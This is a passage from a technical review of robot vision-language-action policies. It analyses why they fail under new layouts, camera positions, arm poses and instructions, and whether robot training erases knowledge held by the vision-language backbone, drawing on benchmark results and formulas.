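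Emukpere and colleagues tuned the batch size, the action chunk length and how much of each chunk the robot carried out, but they froze π0.5's backbone and trained only its action expert. For SmolVLA, they used the default settings in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library. *Add SmolVLA (#1175)*, D-Robotics' copy of that code, shows that these settings also train little more than the action expert. If the frozen features don't give an object's position in a form the expert can use, more demonstrations can't change those features.

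Training only the action module can also fail for reasons unrelated to grounding. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a robot benchmark, describes a version of GR00T N1.7 that was trained this way with large batches, received too few updates, and predicted the same output every time. The developers then trained the whole model with smaller batches.

Another limitation is that the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent that received information about the scene directly from the simulator. The researchers kept only its successful attempts. The agent could act on precise positions that are hard to judge from a 256 × 256 image, so its movements may be harder to imitate from camera images than those of a person watching the scene. The study also covers only one simulated task and two policies.

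*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit with a different policy and different demonstrations. The researchers trained OpenVLA in the same simulator to put objects into receptacles, varying the objects, tables and positions. A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, generated the demonstrations. The researchers tried up to 64,000 demonstrations and trained each policy until it stopped improving, but performance levelled off at about 16,000. Short training therefore can't be the only reason extra demonstrations stop helping.

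Reinforcement learning got OpenVLA past this limit on unfamiliar scenes. The policy earned a small reward for grasping and holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it. It matched the best imitation policy under training conditions and did 42.6% better with new objects and tables. It also did better when objects started in new positions or moved during the trial. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of movements it tried during training, and they saw it recover from failed grasps where the imitation policy continued without correcting them. Random placement alone may not provide this practice, because a successful demonstration often contains no mistake to correct. These results are only indirect evidence about grounding, however, since better grasping could account for much of the improvement.

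### Varied layouts that led to grounding

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that policies can learn to follow instructions when positions vary. Its 7,000 simulated demonstrations cover 70 training tasks, with about 100 demonstrations each. Every demonstration has its own layout and distracting objects. Every scene allows more than one familiar task, so the image alone doesn't determine what the robot should do.

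Besides success, the benchmark records whether a failed trial completed a different task. If S is the share of trials that complete the requested task and D the share that complete another one, the language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D).

On the trained tasks in new scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials and had a language-following rate of 87.6%, so it completed the wrong task in about 9% of trials and no task in about 28%. The language-following rate doesn't show what went wrong in that 28%, since a robot that reaches for the wrong object and drops it hasn't completed any task.

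For ten of the tasks, the requested objects were on only one half of the table in training and on the other half in the test. π0.5 succeeded in 68.6% of these trials, with a language-following rate of 84.5%. This success rate can't be compared directly with the lower rate on the full set of 70 tasks, because the tasks differ. On the same tasks, most policies did worse on the new half than on the old one, but π0.5's performance dropped relatively little. A policy that relied on where each object had stood in training would have failed these trials.

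Earlier robot training wasn't necessary for following instructions. Wilcox and colleagues also trained a version of π0 that started from PaliGemma without any earlier robot data. It succeeded in only 30.7% of trials on the trained tasks, but its language-following rate was 80.0%, compared with 18.9% for a diffusion policy trained from scratch. The pretrained backbone therefore seems to help a policy connect words to objects, even when the policy often fails at the movement.

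MESA's results may differ from those of the five-object study because MESA has many more objects and tasks, or because its demonstrations derive from human ones. The number of demonstrations doesn't explain the difference, since MESA used fewer than the whole-workspace experiments did. In MESA, more demonstrations per task nearly always helped when computation was held fixed, though these datasets were small. Adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, again without more computation, brought no consistent gain. The one clear improvement was in π0's success rate on the new half of the table, which rose from 42.2% to 54.4%.

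Varied positions also restored grounding in *CaPtain* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to control a robot by writing code. When most of its training scenes used LIBERO's standard starting states, where an object's position has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm, the model learned to recall positions from the task. Replacing the image did not change the probability that it would produce the same pixel coordinates. After the model was trained on layouts with a standard deviation of about 15 cm, using an image from a different layout lowered the probability of each part of the original coordinates by about 31% on average. The new training also mixed tasks and sometimes hid earlier coordinates from the model, so the new layouts may not explain the whole change.

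This model marks an object in the image, and ordinary software converts that point into a position in space for the arm. The task is harder for VLA policies with an action expert, such as SmolVLA and π0.5, because they have to learn this conversion from demonstrations, along with which object to choose.

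## Moved cameras and changed arm starting poses

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose caused the largest performance losses in LIBERO-Plus. The camera losses are especially hard to explain as the result of a visual shortcut. In the two-view experiments, each camera view was tied to particular tasks, so it worked as a false cue, but standard LIBERO uses a fixed scene camera. A view that never changes gives no information about the task, and it can't be correlated with the right action under Xing and colleagues' definition.

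A policy can still learn a conversion from image positions to table positions that holds only for one camera position. Suppose the camera looks straight down and ten pixels correspond to one centimetre. If someone moves the camera 5 cm to the left, every object appears 50 pixels further to the right, and the arm reaches 5 cm to the right of the correct object.

### Correcting the visual features

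Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, attribute such failures to feature drift. They argue that the rest of the policy would still work if it received features like those in training, and they tested this on π0.5 with a very small correction.

Let F be the matrix of visual tokens, with one row for each image patch and 2,048 columns. The correction is

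F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where γ and β each contain 2,048 learned numbers, one per column, and apply equally to every patch. If the values in one column ran from 2 to 4 in the old view and run from 5 to 9 in the new one, γ = −0.5 and β = −0.5 map them back to the old range. The rest of the policy stays frozen, and the training data are a single demonstration per task from the new view.

Li and colleagues also tried a low-rank update, which adds the product of two small matrices to each of a network's large weight matrices. They applied it to the vision encoder alone and, for comparison, to the whole policy.

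| Version of π0.5 | Trained parameters | Success with new views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 48.5 |
| Scale and shift of visual tokens | about 4,000 | 87.1 |
| Low-rank update of the vision encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| Low-rank update of the whole policy | 467 million | 90.3 |

About 4,000 numbers that don't depend on the instruction can't store the movements for 40 tasks, so π0.5 must already have had most of the skills it needed. Updating the whole policy also worked no better than updating only the encoder. In another test, some demonstrations had awkward grasps or delays, and the encoder update still gave a 90.7% success rate. A policy that learned its movements from these demonstrations would probably have done worse.

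However, every correction was fitted to demonstrations from the new view, so it also supplied coverage. The result shows that π0.5 needs very little coverage of a new view, but leaves open whether it needs any. The larger update may not have helped because one demonstration per task was too little to make use of 467 million parameters.

It is also unclear how the scale and shift work. They can't move information from one patch to another, so in the example above the object would still appear 50 pixels too far to the right. The later layers must therefore handle the new positions. Perhaps π0.5 learned to handle several viewpoints during its earlier training on many robots, and the shift β signals to the later layers which one applies. In that case the correction would select an existing skill as much as it repairs distorted features.

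The correction also doesn't show what the original policy relied on. A policy that used the camera view to choose its task would also improve if the new view's features became more like the old ones. Li and colleagues prove that the change in a policy's actions is at most a constant times the drift in its features, but they assume this drift is the only cause of failure. In their two-dimensional plot of the visual tokens, those from the new view form a separate cluster, which moves next to the old one after the encoder update. Any encoder whose output depends on the camera's position could produce two clusters, whether or not the difference harms the policy. LIBERO's fixed camera is better evidence against a task shortcut than any of these results.

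### Separating the data from the training objective

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the training data and objective separately. They fine-tuned π0.5 in four ways and masked the wrist camera throughout, because LIBERO-Plus doesn't move that camera and the policy could otherwise rely on it.

The first policy trained only on the usual camera view. The second trained on LIBERO-Plus's public recordings from many views. For the third, the researchers reset the simulator to stored moments from the original demonstrations and rendered each moment twice, from the usual camera and from a moved one. This gave 338,575 image pairs, and the two images in each pair share one correct action. The fourth policy trained on the same pairs with an added penalty for giving different actions for the two views. The table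 shows success rates in percent.

| Training | Usual camera | All moved cameras | Changed distance | Moved around the scene | Turned on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 91.1 | 16.8 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 45.7 |
| Mixed views | 78.7 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Paired views | 93.6 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Paired views with consistency penalty | 94.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 90.6 |

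The penalty acts on π0.5's flow-matching velocities. Write u for the correct velocity, v₀ for the prediction from the usual view and v₁ for the prediction from the moved one. The loss for a pair is

L = ½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖².

With v̄ for the average of the two predictions and δ for half their difference, this becomes

L = ‖v̄ − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖δ‖²,

if both terms average over the same dimensions. In Huang and colleagues' implementation they don't, and the factor in front of ‖δ‖² is about 2.8. Suppose the correct velocity is 10. Predictions of 9 and 9 have a loss of 1 with or without the penalty. Predictions of 10 and 8 have the same average, but their loss is 2 without the penalty and 3.8 with it. The penalty gives the policy no new information about the right action. It only makes errors that depend on the camera more expensive.

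Adding varied views accounts for 58 of the 70 points between the first policy and the last, so most of the loss came from training on too few views. The step from mixed to paired views is harder to interpret. The mixed-view policy succeeded in 78.7% of trials with the usual camera and lost four points when the camera moved, while the paired-view policy lost 14. The mixed-view policy therefore scored lower because it was weaker in general, not because it was more sensitive to the camera.

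The third and fourth policies give the cleanest comparison because they had the same data and training budget. Over three training runs each, the third scored between 79.2% and 80.7% and the fourth between 86.9% and 87.6%. So a policy trained on both views of a scene, with the same correct action for each, can still act differently depending on the view.

The researchers also applied the penalty to mismatched pairs, so that it pulled together the predictions for different moments. Success dropped to 25.8% with moved cameras and to 50.8% with the usual camera. This rules out that the penalty helps merely by making the policy's outputs smoother.

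In the main test, the training cameras came from the same range as the test cameras. When Huang and colleagues withheld part of that range from training, the penalty still helped with distances, rotations and horizontal angles more extreme than those in training. But when the training pairs included a camera raised by 8°, the policy with the penalty did worse than the one without it when the camera was raised by 15°, in both training runs. Success with the usual camera also fell. So the policy had not learned a general rule for converting between views.

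On a real arm with three tasks, the penalty raised successes with the camera in new positions from 48 to 67 out of 90 trials, while successes with the camera in its trained positions stayed about the same (80 and 79). The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, where successes rose from 5 to 14 out of 30. Many of the remaining failures happened just before contact, when the thin headband was hard to see from the new position, and changing the training objective can't supply information that the image doesn't contain.

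Huang and colleagues had first tried to make the policy's features, rather than its actions, stable across views. In one attempt they gave π0.5 extra tokens designed to be independent of the view, and it succeeded in only 15.3% of trials with moved cameras. Replacing these tokens with shuffled or constant ones gave similar results, so the policy was probably ignoring them and using its ordinary visual features. Adding stable features doesn't help if the policy can still act on unstable ones. The scale and shift avoid this problem because they change the only visual features that π0.5 receives.

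### Recording with a moving camera

Varied views help only if they don't become cues themselves, as they did when each task had its own view. *The Moving Eye* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by mounting the scene camera on a second robot arm, which moves it continuously while the first arm works. Each stage of a task then appears from many angles, so the camera's position is a weak predictor of what the robot should do next. The study also varies the objects' positions.

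A GR00T N1 policy trained with one fixed camera view succeeded in 85% of trials when the camera was still and 43% when it moved. With training on a mix of moving-camera and still-camera recordings, the rates were 86% and 83%. The best mix for this policy was one part moving-camera recordings to three parts recordings in which the camera changed position only between groups of episodes.

Policies trained only on recordings with a moving camera did worst, even though these recordings break the link between view and task most thoroughly and should have worked best if false cues were the main problem. In a task where the robot put pens in a holder while the camera moved, the policy trained only on such recordings succeeded in 54.8% of trials, compared with 80.5% for still cameras in varied positions and 89.0% for a mixture of both. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty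 of learning from images that change so much. Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and an older imitation method called ACT also did better with a mixture than with still cameras alone, but the best proportions differed.

In another experiment, the robot learned to pick up five other objects from recordings with a single fixed view. Replacing half of these recordings with pen recordings from varied views raised success under a moving camera from 43% to 83%, even though the scene camera had only ever shown the policy those five objects from one position. Much of what the policy learned about viewpoints must therefore have transferred between tasks. This transfer is easier to explain if the fixed-view policy lacked a general geometric skill than if it used the view to identify its task.

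Tang and colleagues also describe a shortcut that more camera positions don't prevent. They trained a policy on varied views but kept the pen holder in a fixed position. When they moved the holder by its own diameter, success fell from 95.0% to 71.9%. When they trained on the mixed recordings, in which the holder's position also varied, success fell only from 91.9% to 90.6%. The varied holder positions probably matter more here than the moving camera, but the experiment changed both.

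### Actions in a local frame

Most VLA policies output movements along fixed world axes, so they have to learn different outputs for the same action when an object faces a different way. For example, pulling a drawer open by 5 cm is (5, 0, 0) if the drawer faces along the x-axis and (0, 5, 0) if it faces along the y-axis.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, have the policy first predict a rotation R from its current input. It then chooses a movement in this rotated, local frame and converts it back:

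Δx_world = R Δx_local.

With a suitable R for each drawer, both local movements are (5, 0, 0). The policy builds its local movements from a small set of learned components that all tasks share. It learns the correct frame from ordinary demonstrations, without anyone labeling it.

On LIBERO-Plus, this policy succeeded in 69.7% of trials with moved cameras, compared with 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, and in 66.0% of trials with changed arm starting poses, compared with 37.2%. The larger gain with arm poses makes sense, because a local frame can make similar movements look alike wherever the arm starts. It helps less with a moved camera because the policy still has to predict R from the altered image.

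But better geometry can't be the whole explanation, because success with changed lighting also rose, from 85.8% to 98.3%, a larger gain than with moved cameras. The new policy may simply be better overall. Yang and colleagues tested the local frame and the shared components separately but give only average success, which was 93.8% with neither, 94.7% with the frame alone, 94.4% with the components alone and 96.9% with both. These figures don't show how much the frame contributes when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. A local frame also isn't necessary for coping with new arm poses, since π0.5 reached 77.5% on the same kind of change without one.

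### The robot's readings of its own position

Many policies also receive measurements of the robot's own state, such as its joint angles or the gripper's position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested whether policies rely on these readings too much. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The results table shows successes out of 30 trials.

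| Version of π0 | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With state readings | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Height reading shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random noise added to the height reading in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without state readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without state readings, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting the reading restored every success without any demonstrations at the new heights, so it is a cleaner test than correcting the visual features, which needed data from the new view. π0 could already perform the movement and handle the changed images, and it failed only because of the misleading reading.

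This is a shortcut in the formal sense. Grasping the pen depends on the gripper's height above the table. The table never moved in training, so the gripper's absolute height always gave the same information, and the policy learned to use it. Unlike a fixed camera view, this reading changes throughout the movement and predicts the next action. It is best called a state shortcut because the cue is neither visual nor verbal, and new backgrounds and camera angles wouldn't remove it.

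Training on a wider range of table heights did not make the policy reliable outside that range. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy with state readings succeeded in only 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Removing the readings worked only if the policy output movements relative to the gripper's current pose. When it output absolute target positions or joint angles, success at new heights stayed at zero, even without state readings.

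The overhead camera caused separate problems. With the table at 100 cm, the policy without state readings failed every trial when it used the overhead camera and succeeded in all of them when it used only the wrist cameras. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its images of the pen and the holder change little when the table is higher.

These experiments moved tables, objects and robot mounts, but not the arm's starting pose. The difference matters because when only the starting pose changes, the objects stay where they were, and the policy can use an accurate state reading to work out how far to move. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that such information can help. They trained versions of one policy on standard LIBERO-Spatial and tested them on the LIBERO-Plus variants of that suite. The action module received past actions instead of state readings. Success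 rates are in percent.

| Information about the robot's state | Camera | Arm pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 54.0 | 90.1 |
| State readings to the backbone | 87.2 | 62.2 | 96.6 |
| Past actions to the action module | 62.8 | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| Both | 77.9 | 73.4 | 88.8 |

Wu, Liao and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Zhao and colleagues because the earlier study supplied the readings only to the part of the policy that generates actions. The type of change seems at least as important, because a new table height changes which movement is right for a given reading, while a new camera or starting pose does not. The gain with moved cameras could come partly from a shortcut, since a policy given its gripper's position can follow a familiar route even if it interprets the scene poorly. The improvement with new layouts suggests that the shortcut isn't the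 whole explanation, although many of those layouts leave the target in place.

More direct evidence about starting poses comes from Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*. Their humanoid robot, controlled by GR00T N1.5, had to pick up an apple on its left or right. From one starting pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple was on the left. They measure this preference early in each trial as

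H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L),

where A_R and A_L are the amounts of movement the policy commands on each side. Averaging H over trials with the apple on the left and trials with it on the right gives the policy's bias, and half the difference between the two averages shows how strongly it responds to the apple. If H is 0.4 with the apple on the left and 0.6 with it on the right, the bias is 0.5 and the response only 0.1. A policy that scores −0.5 and 0.5 has no bias and a response of 0.5.

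Jung and Park then swapped the values of two right-arm joints between two starting poses that led to different behaviour, and found that these joints controlled which hand the policy tended to use. The swap doesn't isolate the effect of the state readings, because it also changes how the arm looks to the cameras. But the policy was using the wrong hand, which a slightly misjudged distance can't explain.

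Their training data suggest how such a preference could arise. An earlier set of 306 demonstrations used two starting poses, each paired with an apple position, so the pose predicted where the robot should reach. A new set of 304 used eight poses, with the apple on the left and right equally often for each. Policies trained on the new set performed much better from changed starting poses. But the new set both removed the correlation and covered more poses, so the comparison can't show whether the earlier policies did worse because they relied on the correlation or because they were trained on too few poses. Coverage clearly mattered for one pose from which the policy often failed. Adding demonstrations from nearby poses raised success there from 30% to 75%.

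## Whether robot training erases what the backbone knew

Changed cameras and starting poses mostly affect how a policy moves. Robot training may also damage abilities the backbone learned from web data, such as recognising a yield sign or treating "cooktop" and "stove" as the same thing. A policy could then fail on new objects and instructions even if its training data contained no false cues.

### How an action loss changes the backbone

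Write h for the backbone's features, θ for its weights, g for the action expert that turns h into an action a, and L for the training loss. Training adjusts θ using the gradient

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a)(∂g/∂h)(∂h/∂θ).

A new action expert starts from random weights, so the first gradients it passes to the backbone push the backbone's features in directions that have little to do with the task. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) argues that this makes policies worse at following instructions. Policies that output actions as tokens have no such expert, but *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu et al., 2025) points out a related problem. Developers often represent actions with the tokens that the backbone is least likely to produce, so the backbone has to change a great deal to produce them.

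Narrow robot data damages the backbone's knowledge throughout training. If no recording requires the robot to tell a yield sign from a stop sign, losing that distinction doesn't raise the action loss, and updates made for other reasons can gradually overwrite it.

### Testing what a policy still knows

Question-answering tests show the most dramatic forgetting. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA's original backbone, Prismatic, scores 42.5% on questions about text in images, while OpenVLA scores 0%. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL only on robot data lowered its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on a test of recognizing whether objects are present in an image.

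These scores probably exaggerate the loss. The object test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far higher than 0.04%. OpenVLA also scores 0% on the English version of the benchmark MMBench but 43.0% on the Chinese version, which suggests that it often fails to produce a usable answer, regardless of what it can still recognise. The scores also don't predict robot performance well. π0.5 scores only 6.8% on the English version, yet it is among the best policies in most tests of new conditions.

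In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) had simulated robots answer 1,720 questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures. Each question ran twice with the pictures swapped, so a policy that always went left would score 50%. The seven VLA policies did well on simple concepts but fell further behind their original backbones on richer ones. Linear classifiers could often read the correct answer from a policy's middle layers even when the robot chose the wrong picture, so some of the knowledge had survived robot training without guiding the robot's choice. The signal weakened in the upper layers.

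### Aligning visual features with a teacher

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic on eight kinds of concept, such as traffic signs. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board showing a given sign, and Prismatic was asked where that board was in the same scenes. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for a version of OpenVLA trained with the paper's remedy.

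| Concept | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 | 27 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | 29 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 | 42 |

OpenVLA's unchanged score on colour shows that it could make the movement, so poor control can't explain the drops elsewhere. The researchers suggest that knowledge of colour survived because it is useful in robot data, while signs and weather icons don't appear in that data. But this test can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that no longer affects the action.

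OpenVLA's attention was also more diffuse and often missed the named object. In a two-dimensional plot, its features for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" overlapped, whereas Prismatic's formed separate clusters. Such plots can hide differences in the full set of features. A linear classifier using OpenVLA's visual features to sort ordinary photographs into 100 categories was 79.9% accurate before OpenVLA was fine-tuned on a new robot task and 77.5% accurate afterwards. The loss is small, but OpenVLA had already gone through its large-scale robot training, so the comparison misses any damage from that first stage.

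Their remedy adds a second objective during fine-tuning. A frozen vision model, the teacher, turns each image patch j into a vector zⱼ. A fixed projection converts the policy's own features for that patch into a vector uⱼ of the same size, and the total loss is

L = L_action − (λ/k) Σⱼ cos(uⱼ, zⱼ),

where k is the number of patches and λ = 0.2 worked best. The loss falls when the policy's features point in the same direction as the teacher's. The projection stays fixed because a trainable one could match the teacher by itself and leave the policy's features unchanged.

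The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. Their results, averaged for each kind of change, show that alignment raised success from 53% to 61% with new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with visual changes, and from 33% to 39% with changes to positions and starting poses. The largest single gain, from 43% to 58%, came when objects started in new positions.

These gains are only weak evidence that forgetting caused the original failures. Better recognition of signs wouldn't help a robot reach a moved object, and most sign and icon scores stayed about the same or fell after alignment. The teacher was also a different, stronger vision model. With alignment, the photograph classifier reached 82.1%, above its accuracy before fine-tuning, so the method added useful visual information as well as preserving what the backbone already had.

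### Knowledge insulation

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training thin. It considers the experiments by Driess and colleagues the clearest controlled result. Their method, knowledge insulation, trains the backbone and the action expert together but gives them different objectives:

- The backbone learns to predict robot actions as discrete tokens. It also practises on web data, including image captions, questions and object locations.
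- The action expert learns continuous movements from the backbone's features, as in π0.
- A stop-gradient prevents the expert's loss from changing the backbone. In the chain-rule expression above, this sets the expert's contribution to ∂L/∂θ to zero.

The discrete tokens are essential because predicting them teaches the backbone to represent what the robot needs. The discrete and continuous actions can't attend to each other, so the model can't predict one by copying the other. After training, the robot uses only the continuous actions, which are faster to generate.

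In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead, while the insulated policy followed the instruction. In a kitchen the policies had not seen, removing the stop-gradient made the robot worse at following instructions about which items to put in a drawer. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach similar performance. Results on the DROID robot set-up were less clear. The insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

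π0's slow learning complicates the comparison, since a policy may follow instructions poorly because it has had too little training. The version without the stop-gradient is a fairer control, because its backbone also learned from discrete tokens. That version followed instructions well on table clearing when its training included web data, so the stop-gradient isn't always necessary. Web data mattered most when the robot had to handle objects absent from its robot data. But mixing in such data doesn't reliably preserve question answering, since *TwinBrainVLA* found that equal amounts of robot and web data still failed to prevent the collapse.

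### Actions written as text

Hancock and colleagues try to make robot data resemble what the backbone already knows. They used Gemini, a Google vision-language model, to relabel Bridge recordings with a subtask, a rough description of the movement such as "move left", and a list of movements written as ordinary numbers. Their policy, VLM2VLA, generates these in order:

p(l, m, a | o, L) = p(l | o, L) p(m | l, o) p(a | m, l, o),

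where L is the full instruction, o the image, l the subtask, m the movement plan and a the action. The researchers then trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 with low-rank updates only, which change the backbone relatively little.

Most of Gemma's question-answering ability survived. Its score on questions about text in images fell only from 68.9% to 64.9%. On a real robot arm, the policy could follow instructions in languages absent from the robot data. It also succeeded in 60% of trials when told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in that data.

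The comparison with OpenVLA is confounded because VLM2VLA has a larger backbone and uses a separate Gemini model to check whether each subtask is complete. OpenVLA also did better on the two simplest familiar tasks. A better control is a version of VLM2VLA that had the same training but wrote its numbers with rarely used tokens. It scored 64.2% on the questions about text, almost the same as VLM2VLA, but succeeded in only nine of its 30 Ash Ketchum trials, while VLM2VLA succeeded in 18 of 30. Low-rank training had preserved the knowledge in both versions, but ordinary numbers seem to have made that knowledge easier to use for choosing an action.

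VLM2VLA takes a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of actions, which is too slow for many tasks, and it can move the gripper but not rotate it.

### Right intentions and failed movements

If robot training had erased most of the backbone's knowledge, policies should often approach the wrong object. *From Intention to Execution* tests this on 50 simulated tasks and counts the intention as correct if the gripper comes close to the right object, even if the policy never grasps it. The table gives percentages for π0 fine-tuned on Bridge. The last column is the success rate divided by the intention rate.

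| Condition | Correct intention | Success | Success given correct intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 47.6 | 48 |
| Unfamiliar destination object | 100 | 24.4 | 24 |
| Object described indirectly | 89.5 | 26.4 | 29 |
| Indirect description, with distractors | 38.9 | 10.6 | 27 |

When the destination was unfamiliar, π0 always approached the right object, so every failure came after the approach. When the instruction described the object indirectly, adding distractors more than halved the number of correct approaches but barely changed how often a correct approach led to success. For example, when the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable and a toy rabbit stood nearby, π0 often disturbed the wrong object. The tasks differ between rows, so the figures only roughly separate failures to approach the right object from failures after a correct approach.

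High intention rates are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. A policy can often approach the right object without using the instruction. Combining indirect wording with distractors makes the test harder, and all four policies with vision-language backbones then had intention rates of only 39% to 56%. PaliGemma, π0's original backbone, showed considerable understanding of similar questions before robot training.

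Another result in the study also hints at forgetting. A version of π0 that started from PaliGemma and trained only on Bridge had a correct intention in 55.0% of these hardest trials, against 38.9% for the version with far more robot training. But the Bridge-only version also did better on the original tasks (68.1% against 47.6%), so the version with more robot training may simply have adapted poorly to Bridge.

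In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more failures of understanding. They wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions and left the scenes unchanged. Success fell by 23 to 52 percentage points across seven policies, and simple synonyms for objects caused much of the drop. In 80% to 96% of failures, the arm's path diverged from the correct one, which the researchers interpret as misidentifying the task. The results probably differ from those of *From Intention to Execution* because the LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene that gives no hint of which task is meant, so a misunderstood word is much more likely to send the arm the wrong way.

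Language and vision also don't seem to fail together. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus ranked only fourth on LIBERO-Para. A general loss of backbone knowledge would be more likely to harm both.

### Freezing the backbone

Freezing the backbone should help if changes to it are the main problem, but in *LIBERO-Para* it made π0.5 both weaker overall and more sensitive to wording. When instructions were paraphrased, the fully trained version's success rate fell from 97.6% to 71.4%, while the version that trained only the action expert fell from 78.6% to 39.1%. The fully trained version therefore kept 73% of its original success, and the frozen version kept half. One possible reason is that the action expert saw too few instructions to learn to connect the frozen features of "stove" and "cooktop" to the same movements.

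π0.5's backbone had already been through earlier robot training, so this experiment doesn't test untouched web knowledge. Driess and colleagues did so by freezing PaliGemma itself, and the policy scored 0% at folding shirts. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, freezing only OpenVLA's vision encoder during fine-tuning left success at 1% to 5% in every test. A frozen backbone can support a working policy, as SmolVLA shows, but preserved features don't help if the rest of the policy can't turn them into actions.

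*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes an alternative that leaves training alone and merges model weights afterwards to restore the lost language abilities.

### Separating understanding from execution

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current success rates can't show whether web knowledge helps a robot act. They divide what a policy needs into z_sem, its interpretation of the image and instruction, and z_phys, physical facts such as mass and friction. In their view, developers implicitly assume that

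π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

which means that understanding the task is enough to choose the right movement. A success could come from good understanding, good physical control or similarity to the training data. Even if a test separates these, it may not show whether the ability came from web data or robot data, because an object that is new to the robot may be common on the web. Most benchmarks also include only feasible tasks, so they can't reveal whether a policy has lost its backbone's ability to recognise an impossible instruction.

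One proposal is to change one factor at a time. Researchers would test understanding by changing the words while keeping the physical conditions fixed. They would test physical control by changing the pose, friction or weight while keeping the instruction and type of object fixed. They would score each trial separately for choosing correctly and for completing the movement. An instruction such as "pick up the heavier cup" would be especially useful when the cups look identical, because the policy couldn't solve it by matching the words to the image. However, the robot would have to lift both cups and remember the result, so a policy without memory could fail even if it understood "heavier".

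The paper's claim that web data can't supply physical knowledge is too strong. A backbone can learn from text that steel is heavy and ice is slippery, even if it can't see how full a closed bottle is. Existing tests also separate understanding from execution better than the paper suggests, since intention rates and crossed tests record what the robot attempted.

These two scores alone can't show that forgetting caused a failure. Researchers would need to test the original backbone on the same question, check whether the trained policy's features still contain the answer, and restore the missing information to see whether the robot's choice changes. The cube-placing study did only the first two.

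### How forgetting contributes to shortcuts

Forgetting can cause failures without any shortcut, and OpenVLA's trouble with weather icons may be an example. For familiar objects and instructions, forgetting is better understood as making shortcuts easier to learn, because a policy that understands words less well gains less from using the instruction.

The knowledge-insulation experiments support this view because the stop-gradient improved instruction following without removing any correlations from the robot data. But a policy with a preserved backbone can still learn to rely on the scene instead of the instruction when the scene already reveals the task. Driess and colleagues suggest that correlations in the training data are why their policy still sometimes ignores instructions.

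Forgetting and shortcut learning can also result from the same training data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made a real robot rely more on its cameras and follow other instructions less well. Because the data contained only one instruction, the policy could fit it without using language. In simulation, fine-tuning on new tasks lowered success on ten earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. Mixing in the policy's own recordings of the earlier tasks reduced this loss, but those recordings both refresh old skills and bring back varied instructions, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

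π0.5 shows the limits of preserving knowledge. Its attention still follows moved objects, unlike π0's, yet it was just as prone to the camera shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues compared different backbones but not insulated and uninsulated versions of one policy, which would test the effect of forgetting more directly.

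## More environments and objects in the training data

A policy with an intact backbone can still fail if its demonstrations cover too few environments and objects. If that is the cause, recording demonstrations in more places and with more objects should help. Several research groups have tested this on real robots, where a new room changes the lighting, furniture and clutter at once.

### Which visual changes hurt most

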